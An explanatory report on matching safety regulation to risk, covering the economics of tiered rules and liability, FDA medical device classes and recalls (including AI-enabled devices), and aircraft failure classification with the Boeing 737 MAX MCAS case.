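# Tiered and preemptive safety rules for AI: how regulation could be matched to risk

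## How tiered rules work and what acting before harm means

Tiered regulation puts the heaviest safety duties on the products, activities or companies that could do the most harm. A regulator sorts what it oversees into classes, or tiers, and sets different duties for each. Governments have long regulated medical devices, aircraft, chemicals and banks this way. More recently, the European Union, California and New York have applied the method to artificial intelligence (AI).

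Many tiered rules are also preemptive, meaning that the duties apply before anyone has come to harm. A reactive measure, such as a lawsuit, a recall or a fine, begins only after harm or a violation. (In American law, "preemption" also refers to federal law overriding state law.) A rule can be preemptive without being tiered, like a speed limit that is the same on every road. Rules can also be matched to risk but take effect only after an accident. For example, Steven Shavell notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that courts hold people who use explosives to a stricter form of liability than most others who cause accidents.

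Tiered rules for AI rely on a few technical terms. Developers train a model, such as the program behind a chatbot, by running it over enormous amounts of data and adjusting it as they go. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares it to counting bead movements on an abacus. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26, ten times as many. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so the group changes with every round of releases, and each law defines it differently. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a user make a biological weapon. Counting training compute is far easier than running an evaluation, but it gives little direct information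 about danger.

### The parts of a tiered rule

Anyone who drafts a tiered rule has to decide what to sort, what measure to sort it by, who does the sorting, what each tier requires, and how the boundaries will change over time.

Tiered rules can sort products, uses of a product, or companies. An AI law could sort models by their abilities, developers by their revenue, or uses, such as screening job applicants versus recommending films. This choice also determines what falls under the rules at all. Julia Black, a scholar of regulation interviewed in The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, distinguishes this regulatory perimeter from the grading of duties inside it. In many schemes, the lowest tier is everything outside the perimeter.

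Ideally, regulators would assign tiers by expected harm, but they can rarely observe it in advance. They instead use a proxy for risk that is easy to measure, most often size. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, define tiering as placing lighter requirements on smaller firms, and their argument for it concerns cost more than danger. Where compliance has economies of scale, a small firm pays more per unit of output to meet the same rule. Under some conditions, a tiered rule can then leave some people better off than a uniform one and nobody worse off.

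Size can be a poor guide to harm, however. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, points out that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the damage, partly because the exemption draws harmful activity towards them. One study Kaplow cites, on American air pollution, found that production shifted to new small plants that inspectors rarely visited, and air quality suffered. Others found that firms stayed small to avoid French labour rules that start at fifty employees, or American securities reporting. In Kaplow's model, the incentive to shrink can be too weak as well as too strong, because a firm that shrinks to escape regulation causes more harm per unit but also makes fewer units. Economists usually treat such bunching below a threshold as purely a loss.

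Regimes differ in who assigns the risk levels. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes environmental regimes in England and Ireland where firms often score themselves, a Portuguese one where the regulator can hire an outside body to do the scoring, and financial supervision, where scores rest mainly on officials' judgement. A company usually knows most about its own product but has an obvious reason to rate its risk low. Officials can favour higher ratings. Black writes in *The Regulatory Review* that each division of an agency tends to argue that its own field is high-risk because that brings in resources, and that officials push classifications up further because they fear a failure on their watch.

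The duties might increase from tier to tier, from registering a product, to testing it and reporting accidents, to waiting for official permission. How steeply they rise depends on how much failure the regulator will tolerate. Black and Baldwin call this the regulator's risk appetite and say that in practice it is often a political matter. Light rules in the bottom tier also carry a risk, because many small harms can add up to a large one.

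Boundaries also go out of date. Sexton cites the research group Epoch AI, which counts at least 30 models past the EU's compute threshold by June 2025 and projects hundreds by 2030. By then, a threshold meant for a few exceptional models will cover many ordinary ones unless someone has the authority to move it. Canada's banking regulator has a modest way to watch for such drift. Black and Baldwin report that its supervisors record whether they expect a risk score to rise or fall, and over what period.

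### When a safeguard is worth its cost

The basic test is a comparison of expected benefit with cost. A safeguard is worth requiring when

share of harm prevented × probability of harm × size of harm > cost of the safeguard.

Suppose one product on a market has an expected harm of $10 million a year, and 100 other products have an expected harm of $10,000 each. (Expected harm is probability times size, so the $10 million might be a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a $1 billion accident.) A safety test costs $100,000 a year per product and halves the harm. Testing all 101 products costs $10.1 million and prevents $5.5 million of harm, a net loss of $4.6 million. Testing only the dangerous product costs $100,000 and prevents $5 million of harm, a net gain of $4.9 million. The right threshold for requiring the test in this market is an expected harm of $200,000 a year, where the harm prevented equals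 the price of the test.

Real safeguards come in degrees, and Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, analyzes this more general case. A party spends x on care, and an accident does harm h. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar reduces it by less. Society's total cost is x + p(x)h, which is lowest when one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. The greater h is, the more care is worth taking. If the regulator knows the spread of h across all parties but cannot tell one party from another, it has to set a single standard, and the best one is the level of care that suits the average h. Parties with below-average h then spend too much on care, and those with above-average h spend too little. The simplest argument for tiers is that even a rough sorting lets the regulator replace this one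 average with several that are closer to the parties' actual h.

A Federal Reserve (2025) analysis reaches a similar result for bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. In its example, a severe shock cuts the value of a risky asset by 10 percent and that of a safe one by 2 percent. A flat requirement would have to be 10 percent on everything to keep a bank solvent whatever mix it holds. Requiring 10 percent on the risky asset and 2 percent on the safe one gives the same protection with less capital.

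All of this assumes that the sorting is right. Misclassification can go in either direction, and in the example of the 101 products the two errors have very different prices. If the dangerous product lands in the lower tier, nobody tests it and the whole $4.9 million gain disappears. If a low-risk product lands in the upper tier, its maker spends $100,000 to prevent $5,000 of harm, a loss of $95,000. Let m be the chance that the regulator places the dangerous product too low, and f the share of low-risk products that it places too high. The expected gain, in millions of dollars, is then

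4.9 × (1 − m) − 9.5 × f.

With both error rates at 10 percent, the gain falls from $4.9 million to about $3.5 million. At 30 percent it is under $0.6 million. It turns negative a little above 34 percent, so above that point the regulator would do better to test nothing.

One missed danger costs as much as about 52 needless tests, so regulators have some reason to choose the higher tier when in doubt, at least in a market like this one. Sorting also costs money, and accurate assessments would use up the gain if they cost about $48,500 for each of the 101 products. A crude proxy that is often wrong but costs almost nothing can therefore be better than an accurate but expensive measure.

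The test's weak point is the probability. For rare events, as Black and Baldwin observe, regulators often have too few cases to calculate one reliably, and for some risks they cannot calculate one at all. The test can still help if regulators work out how high the probability must be to justify a safeguard's cost. A $100,000 safeguard that halves a $1 billion harm pays for itself if the yearly probability of that harm is above 1 in 5,000, and people who could never agree on the true figure may be able to agree on whether it is above or below that threshold.

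### Four ways to time a rule

When a tier requires approval before sale, a company may not sell its product until a regulator, or a body the regulator has authorised, has examined the evidence and agreed. This delays every product in the tier, including those that would never have hurt anyone.

Under standing duties, the company can sell without permission as long as it keeps meeting requirements such as testing, keeping records, reporting accidents and admitting inspectors. The regulator can penalise a breach even if no harm has followed.

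A regulator can choose a response in advance that takes effect only when a specified event or test result, called a trigger, occurs. For example, a rule might require a manufacturer to stop sales after the fifth report of a battery overheating. This avoids having to negotiate the response during an emergency, but it works only if someone is measuring the right thing and the trigger occurs while there is still time to act.

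Liability rules apply after harm occurs, when courts order the injurer to compensate the victim. Under strict liability, the injurer always pays. Under the negligence rule, which is more common, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the court considers due.

Liability is reactive, but it changes behaviour in advance because people who expect to pay for accidents try to avoid them. If the 101 products were subject to strict liability and had no regulator, the maker of the dangerous product would expect to pay $10 million a year in damages, so it would buy the $100,000 test to save $5 million. The other makers would not buy the test, because it would save them only $5,000 each. The gain would be the same $4.9 million, but no official would have to sort the products. Anyone arguing for preemptive rules therefore has to explain why liability would fall short.

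### When regulation beats liability

In the standard account, Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Companies usually understand their own operations better than an agency does, which is often a reason to prefer liability to regulation. But an agency can have the advantage when much the same facts bear on many cases. Dewees (1992), in *The Comparative Efficacy of Tort Law and Regulation*, applies Shavell's factors to pollution, where an agency can gather the facts about a pollutant once, while courts would have to hear them again in every suit. Regulation also has the advantage where companies underestimate a danger that the regulator understands.

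Ability to pay matters because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose the dangerous product carries that 1-in-100 yearly chance of a $1 billion accident, and its maker has assets of $15 million. The maker's expected payment is only $150,000 a year. The test would halve that, saving $75,000, which is less than the price of the test, so the maker skips a safeguard worth $4.9 million to society. The test would pay for itself only if the maker had more than $20 million in assets. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It makes company size a troublesome proxy because, as Kaplow remarks, small firms are the least able to pay for the harm they do, yet regulation often exempts them.

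A low chance of being sued can weaken the incentive just as much. Pollution may do a little harm to many people, or cause illness years later. Courts have traditionally asked whether the defendant more likely than not caused the plaintiff's injury. Dewees shows that, under this standard, a discharge could raise a population's lung cancer rate by a third without any patient being able to win a suit. In principle, courts could correct for this by raising damages. Shavell explains that if only one injurer in four pays, quadrupling damages restores the incentive. But this fails when the higher damages exceed the defendant's assets.

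Shavell (2012) shows that the negligence rule saves on enforcement costs because courts examine conduct only after harm has occurred, while inspectors check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong. Once a case begins, though, legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, according to estimates Shavell cites.

In Shavell's 1983 model, the best policy is often to combine regulation with liability and set the regulatory standard lower than it would be if regulation were used alone. The standard guarantees a minimum of care, and liability leads the more dangerous parties to take more. This stops working when injurers can pay very little or victims seldom sue, and regulation then has to control the risk alone. The model also implies that regulation does better relative to liability when the parties under one standard are similar, and tiers that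 sort parties well create such groups.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In his comparison, Shavell takes for granted that a company or agency understands the risk, but with a new technology perhaps nobody does. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which Genus and Stirling review in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but too little is known about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are clear, control has become "costly and slow".

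Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains that many effects show up only when people use a technology on a large scale, by which time businesses and customers depend on it and will defend it. Parson also argues that experience since 1980 has been better than the dilemma suggests. New machines often do harm in familiar ways, through pollutants whose behaviour chemists already understand. In aviation and nuclear power the risks were hard to calculate, yet control was strong because there were relatively few facilities, competent organisations ran them, engineers could add many layers of backup, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. The hard cases were those where scientists discovered a new way of doing harm after the product was already in wide use, as with the refrigerants that deplete the ozone layer. Parson also counts technologies that are difficult to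 define as hard cases, and includes AI among them. A single term covers many different activities, so a rule can easily restrict the wrong ones, and researchers can work around a fixed definition, as they did with early laws against cloning.

The dilemma affects the four timings differently. Approval before sale takes place when a regulator has the most power and the least knowledge. Liability applies when the facts are clearest, but after the damage is done. A trigger fixed in advance is meant to combine some of the early power with some of the later knowledge, since the regulator secures the commitment early and acts on it when evidence arrives. It works only for dangers someone has thought to watch for. Nobody could have written a trigger for ozone loss from refrigerants before chemists identified the reaction in the 1970s.

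Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse. According to Genus and Stirling, that meant keeping several technical options open, preferring small units to a few huge ones, and avoiding large sunk costs where the consequences of a mistake are unknown. Parson is more willing to restrict early. Where waiting could cause serious harm, Parson would have governments accept controls that may prove too strict, provided they can loosen, tighten or redraw them as they learn. Legislatures would have to give technical bodies more authority over where the boundaries lie, and Parson concedes that this moves some power away from elected decision-makers.

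## Medical devices: three risk classes and two routes to market

Before 1976, Congress largely left it to the states to supervise new medical devices, and companies could sell most of them without federal approval. One such product was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device introduced in 1970. Reports linked it to serious infections and several deaths, and thousands of lawsuits followed. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) that many people saw the affair as evidence that lawsuits could not control dangerous devices. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over devices and divided them into three classes by risk.

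Class I holds the least dangerous devices, such as elastic bandages and examination gloves. Their makers must meet only "general controls", such as registering with the FDA, listing their products and labelling them properly. Class II, which includes powered wheelchairs and surgical drapes, adds "special controls" such as performance standards or monitoring after sale. Class III covers devices, such as heart valves and pacemakers, that sustain life, are of substantial importance to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk of injury. The law in principle requires the FDA to approve these devices before they are sold.

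The share of devices in each class is only roughly known. ISPOR's *Medical Devices and in Vitro Diagnostics* puts around 47 percent of devices in Class I. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Medical Device Classification* puts about 43 percent of device types in Class II, and Synectic's *How the FDA Classifies Medical Devices* puts around 10 percent of devices on the market in Class III.

The FDA classifies types of device, not individual products. It recognises about 1,700 types, while Sarata (2023), in *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, puts the number of distinct devices at more than 190,000. Each classification decision therefore covers over a hundred products on average, which keeps the work of classification down.

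A device of a kind that did not exist in 1976 starts in Class III automatically, however harmless it is. This default can regulate a safe new device too strictly, but that is usually a less serious error than regulating a dangerous one too loosely. Since 1997, the maker of a new low- or moderate-risk device has been able to ask the FDA to place it in Class I or II through a procedure called De Novo. The FDA can also move an entire type of device to a higher or lower class as evidence accumulates. However, makers most often get a device out of Class III by showing that it is not really new.

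### Premarket approval

A company seeking premarket approval sends the FDA an application that typically fills several volumes. According to the Supreme Court, it contains every study of the device's safety and effectiveness that the company knows of or reasonably should know of. It also describes the device's components, how it works, how it is manufactured and what will be on its label. The FDA can request more data or consult a panel of outside experts. The Court reported that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application.

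The FDA approves a device if it finds a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, weighing the probable benefit to health against the probable injury. A very risky device can pass if patients have no better alternative. The FDA allowed a heart pump for children with failing hearts, for example, even though fewer than half of the children using it survived. (That pump came through a special procedure for humanitarian devices.)

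After approval, the company needs a supplementary approval to change the design, manufacturing process or label in any way that affects safety. The FDA judges these requests by largely the same criteria as the original application. The company must also keep reporting deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, and the FDA must withdraw its approval if it finds the device unsafe.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms in which premarket approval cost an average of $75 million. The other main route cost $24 million and delayed sales by ten months.

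### Substantial equivalence

The other route is named after section 510(k) of the statute. The company notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to start selling its device. It names a device already on the market, called the predicate, and has to show that its own device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate.

According to a 2012 Congressional Research Service report, also titled *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, a new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and can then pass in either of two ways. It can have the same technological characteristics, or it can have different technology if data demonstrate the device's safety and effectiveness and the technology raises no different safety questions. The company chooses the predicate, though the FDA can reject the choice.

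In 2005, the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through 510(k) and granted premarket approval to 32. A tiered system should produce most of that gap, since low- and moderate-risk devices greatly outnumber high-risk ones. But in 2008 the Supreme Court observed that most new Class III devices were also reaching the market through 510(k).

Some Class III devices could be sold without premarket approval because of how Congress treated devices already on sale in 1976. High-risk devices could stay on the market until the FDA issued a regulation requiring approval for their type. To keep these older products from having an unfair advantage, Congress also let new devices skip approval if they were equivalent to them. The FDA was supposed to review the old Class III types and either move each one to a lower class or call for approval applications. In 2009, thirty-three years after the law passed, it began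 an initiative to finish this review, according to its *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*.

### How a hip implant got through

A 510(k) review compares a new device only with its predicate, which may itself have been cleared because it resembled an earlier device, and so on. Suppose reviewers accept a 5 percent increase in some dimension each time. After twenty clearances, that dimension could be more than two and a half times its original size, even though no reviewer saw a large change.

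*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used FDA documents to reconstruct one such chain of equivalence claims. The implant was DePuy's ASR XL, in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. Its ancestry went back more than five decades and included 95 devices, among them 52 cup components and 15 heads and sleeves for the ball. Companies could claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices as well as to whole ones, so a new combination of parts similar to earlier ones could be cleared without a trial in patients.

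In 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 percent of ASR XL implants had needed a repeat operation within five years. Ardaugh and colleagues note that this was more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. The registry found this by following patients after surgery, and comparing the implant with older devices could not have provided the same evidence. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010.

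### What recalls reveal about the two routes

In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined how devices recalled from 2005 through 2009 had reached the market. They included only the recalls the FDA considered most serious, where a device could cause serious health problems or death. Of these 113 recalls, 80 (71 percent) involved devices cleared through 510(k).

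This is weaker evidence against the 510(k) route than it may seem, because 510(k) clearances made up about 99 percent of the devices that the FDA let through by either route in 2005. Cleared devices were therefore underrepresented on the recall list. That doesn't show that the lighter review was adequate, since devices that need premarket approval are more dangerous to begin with. The study does show that devices capable of killing people were regularly passing through a review meant for low and moderate risks.

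Counting only the most serious recalls also leaves out some important failures. The FDA has a separate three-class scale for recalls and put the hip recall in the middle class (*Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR Acetabular Cup System*, 2011), so the study would not have counted it even if DePuy had recalled the hip a year earlier.

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, a group of medical experts that advised the government, judged the 510(k) process insufficient to ensure safety, as Rogers notes, but the FDA kept it.

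### Moving devices to a lower class

If lighter review lets more unsafe devices reach the market, injuries should rise when the FDA relaxes the rules for a type of device. Rogers tested this using reclassifications the FDA had initiated itself. Twelve device types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, moved from Class III to Class II, and 56, including ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared each with similar types whose class had not changed, or changed only later. The two groups had followed similar trends before the moves, so a later difference between them could plausibly be an effect of the new class.

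Moving devices from Class III to Class II had a large effect on innovation. Patent filings and submissions of new devices more than doubled, and companies that had never dealt with the FDA entered these markets at seven times the earlier rate, though from a very low base. Prices barely changed. There was no consistent change in serious injuries, but Rogers's preferred comparison suggested a sizeable rise in hospitalisations. With only twelve cases, a real increase could easily go undetected.

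Patent gains were smaller when devices moved from Class II to Class I, and they were not statistically significant in the preferred comparison. The number of new companies filing patents rose by 72 percent. Prices of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32 percent, though the estimated drop was less than half as large when human coders rather than a language model matched devices to procedures.

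Surprisingly, hospitalisations linked to these devices were 61 to 71 percent lower than expected from the comparison groups, and deaths seem to have fallen as well. This may be partly because the FDA had picked types with few reported incidents. Rogers tried to correct for this by comparing them with types that had similar records, but the results still apply only to the safer devices within each class, so they don't show what would happen if the FDA moved heart valves to Class II. A good record also doesn't explain why injuries would fall after the rules were relaxed. Rogers argues that they fell because the companies had more to fear from lawsuits.

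### Approval as a shield against lawsuits

In 1996, a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during heart surgery. The doctor had inflated it to ten atmospheres, above its rated limit of eight, and the label advised against using it in arteries like Riegel's. Riegel and his wife, Donna, sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, under New York law, alleging that the catheter's design, label and manufacture were defective. The catheter was a Class III device with premarket approval, and in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the approval barred their claims.

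The 1976 law forbids states to set requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Court reasoned that a duty under state negligence law is such a requirement. The FDA approves a particular design and forbids the company to depart from it, so a jury that found the design negligent would be demanding something different. Design claims over devices with only a 510(k) clearance could go ahead, because the Court had held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that clearance only exempts a device from approval and does not require it to take any particular form. Patients can still sue over an approved device if the company violated the FDA's own rules.

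The Congressional Research Service collects the arguments of those who support the shield against lawsuits. They want one national standard and trust the FDA's scientists more than juries to balance risks and benefits. They also fear that lawsuits would delay useful devices. Opponents want FDA approval to be a minimum standard. They argue that if patients cannot sue, a company that discovers a danger after approval has less reason to act on it. They also argue that lawsuits can reveal information the FDA never received.

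The opponents have the stronger argument where dangers emerge slowly, because the FDA cannot have weighed them when it approved the device. The shield also largely rules out combining regulation with liability, which often does best in Shavell's model. Bills to reverse the ruling failed in the 2009–2010 Congress.

The shield from lawsuits helps explain Rogers's result. In the 1990s, many Class II devices also had substantial protection from lawsuits, but Class I devices had none, so a company whose product moved from Class II to Class I lost that protection. Safety improved most at large companies, which have the assets to pay damages. Among small companies, the share of injury claims that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply, an example of the judgment-proof problem. The most persuasive evidence comes from 2015, when the FDA relaxed the rules for another group of devices that had no protection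 to lose. Rogers found no change in their safety.

So deregulation did not by itself make devices safer. Under current case law, moving a device from Class III to Class II is the step most likely to expose a company to new lawsuits, because the company loses the protection that comes with premarket approval. Rogers suggests requiring companies with assets below a certain level to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would have a reason to check the companies' safety.

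The effect of moving a device type to a lower class also depends on the type's age. Rogers estimates that a move from Class III to Class II stops worsening safety once a type has been on the market for about 30 years, and a move from Class II to Class I after about 63. By then, engineers know how the devices fail and can write standards to prevent those failures. These figures are rough, since the link with age was weaker under another measure of injuries. Still, more than 80 percent of Class III types have already been on the market for over 30 years, which suggests that the FDA is slow to move devices to a lower class as well as slow to demand approval.

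### AI-enabled devices

The FDA had authorised fewer than 100 AI-enabled devices in 2018 and more than 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Most analyse medical images. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route, as Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) report in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

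AI software fits awkwardly into a system that authorises a fixed product, because a developer may want to retrain a model every few months as hospitals, patients and scanners change. A separate submission for each version would take too long. The FDA therefore lets a company request permission for future updates when it first submits the device, using a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the plan's three parts: a description of the intended changes, an explanation of how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release those updates without another submission. Companies can include a plan in 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval submissions.

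The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, have used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes the conditions. The retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease it correctly rules out). The developers had to test it on patients whose data they had not used in training, and it could not do worse than the previous version in any of the patient subgroups they checked. Because the targets stay the same when the product changes, they guard against the kind of drift that affected the hip implant.

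A plan covers only the changes a company can foresee. It does not allow a model to keep learning on its own, take on new medical uses or be freely swapped for another, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* examines a proposal to bring such plans into European device law and observes that developers of innovative AI often cannot predict their changes at submission.

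Generative AI, which produces text or images and can respond to almost any request, makes prediction even harder. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use it. The FDA's discussion paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). By that measure, software that answers patients' questions could rank well below software that orders treatment, even if both used the same model. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers, supports the idea but wants the FDA to refine it. *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

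Recalls of AI devices already in use give some reason for concern about light review. Lee and colleagues matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 had been recalled, with 182 recalls in all. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty.

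A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link among 903 devices, 43 of which companies had recalled. The recall rate was 7.8 percent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent for those with one. But devices that combined software with hardware were far more likely to be recalled than software alone, and the gap shrank once the researchers adjusted for such differences. For a typical device, they estimated the chance of recall within a year at 4.9 percent without a clinical study and 3.7 percent with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily.

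Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger. In Lee and colleagues' data, publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Their products may also be more widely used, which would make someone more likely to notice a fault.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA either require tests on patients before clearance or issue clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. With an expiring clearance, patients would get the device early, but if the company didn't supply the data, sales would stop without the FDA having to prove harm.

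## Aircraft: safety demands set by the worst possible failure

The FDA puts each type of medical device into one class. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether an aircraft design may fly in the United States, instead looks at every way each system on board could fail, so one airliner has systems in every tier. A broken reading light has no effect on safety, while a jammed rudder could kill everyone aboard, so the manufacturer has to do far more to show that the rudder won't jam.

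The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* states the basic rule for large aircraft, which is that the more severe a failure's effects are, the less likely it must be. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators set a target for the worst outcome, recognize that some failures have no consequences, and define several classes in between.

| Class | Worst effect of the failure | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level |
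|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much thinner safety margins and a harder job for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly thinner safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

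The class also determines how deeply the manufacturer has to analyse a failure, and the FAA's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers the analysis for each class. FAA guidance quoted in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) also says that no catastrophic failure should result from the failure of a single part, however reliable that part is.

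### Where one in a billion comes from

Regulators derived the figure from accident records. Historically, serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. If new designs were to do no worse, all their systems together could cause one accident per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 potential catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

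1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The 100 was little more than a guess, but the other two numbers came from experience.

No manufacturer could check such a target through test flights. To be 95 percent confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion flight hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours. Engineers therefore calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup fails equally often, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. The result is correct only if the failure rates are right and the two sensors are independent.

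Software doesn't fit this method, because it doesn't wear out. A programming mistake is there from the first flight and causes trouble whenever the right conditions arise, so engineers have no failure rate to put into the calculation. DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, instead uses the class of failure to set how much effort developers must put into finding mistakes. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, Level D software 26, and Level E software none. At Level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B they must also try every outcome of each decision in the code, and at Level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

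If a manufacturer puts a failure in too low a class, the design can have fewer backups, the analysis can be shallower and the software can go through less testing. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how that can happen.

### What MCAS did

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an updated version of a jet it had first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which changed how it flew. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the plane's handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When that angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

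The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times as the pilots fought to keep the nose up. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after regulators in China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

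### How one sensor passed

The FAA asked a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. The panel's findings, in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), show that Boeing had classified two different failures. If MCAS stopped working, the effect was minor. If it activated when it shouldn't, the effect was hazardous, with a target of 1 in 10 million. (For ordinary flight, Boeing rated an unwanted activation one class lower, as major.)

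Neither rating was catastrophic, because Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move a little over one degree, which a pilot could overcome. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies supporting it, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found much slower reactions, even to events they expected.

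Boeing had contrary evidence from a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure discovered that Boeing cited this finding repeatedly in internal documents but never gave it to the FAA, which had no rule requiring Boeing to do so.

Under a catastrophic rating, the rule against single failures would have applied, and one sensor would not have been acceptable. Under the hazardous rating, Boeing only had to meet the numerical target. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's safety assessment multiplied the probability of a system failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the plane would be in the relevant flight conditions, so the system could fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the target. The reviewers thought this misused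 the 1-in-1,000 figure, which they understood as a way to choose flight tests.

They found the design too weak even for a failure classed as hazardous. It had no way to compare sensors, and it did not limit MCAS's power enough to keep the effects of a failure within that class. An earlier version, on a military refuelling tanker, had both kinds of protection. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had little power to push the nose down, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

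### How MCAS became more powerful

Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

This made the assumption about how quickly pilots would react far more important. At 0.27 degrees a second, the original MCAS would have reached its limit and stopped after about two seconds, whatever the pilots did. The new version could keep going for about nine seconds and then start again.

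Boeing did not update its system safety assessment to match. The assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values, but the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, and that repeated activations were no worse than one, assuming pilots would correct the stabiliser each time. A separate analysis of combined failures already included a catastrophic case in which one angle-of-attack sensor failed and the other gave false readings. Because nothing could be worse than that, Boeing didn't redo the analysis when it added MCAS, so it never examined what MCAS would do if only one sensor was wrong.

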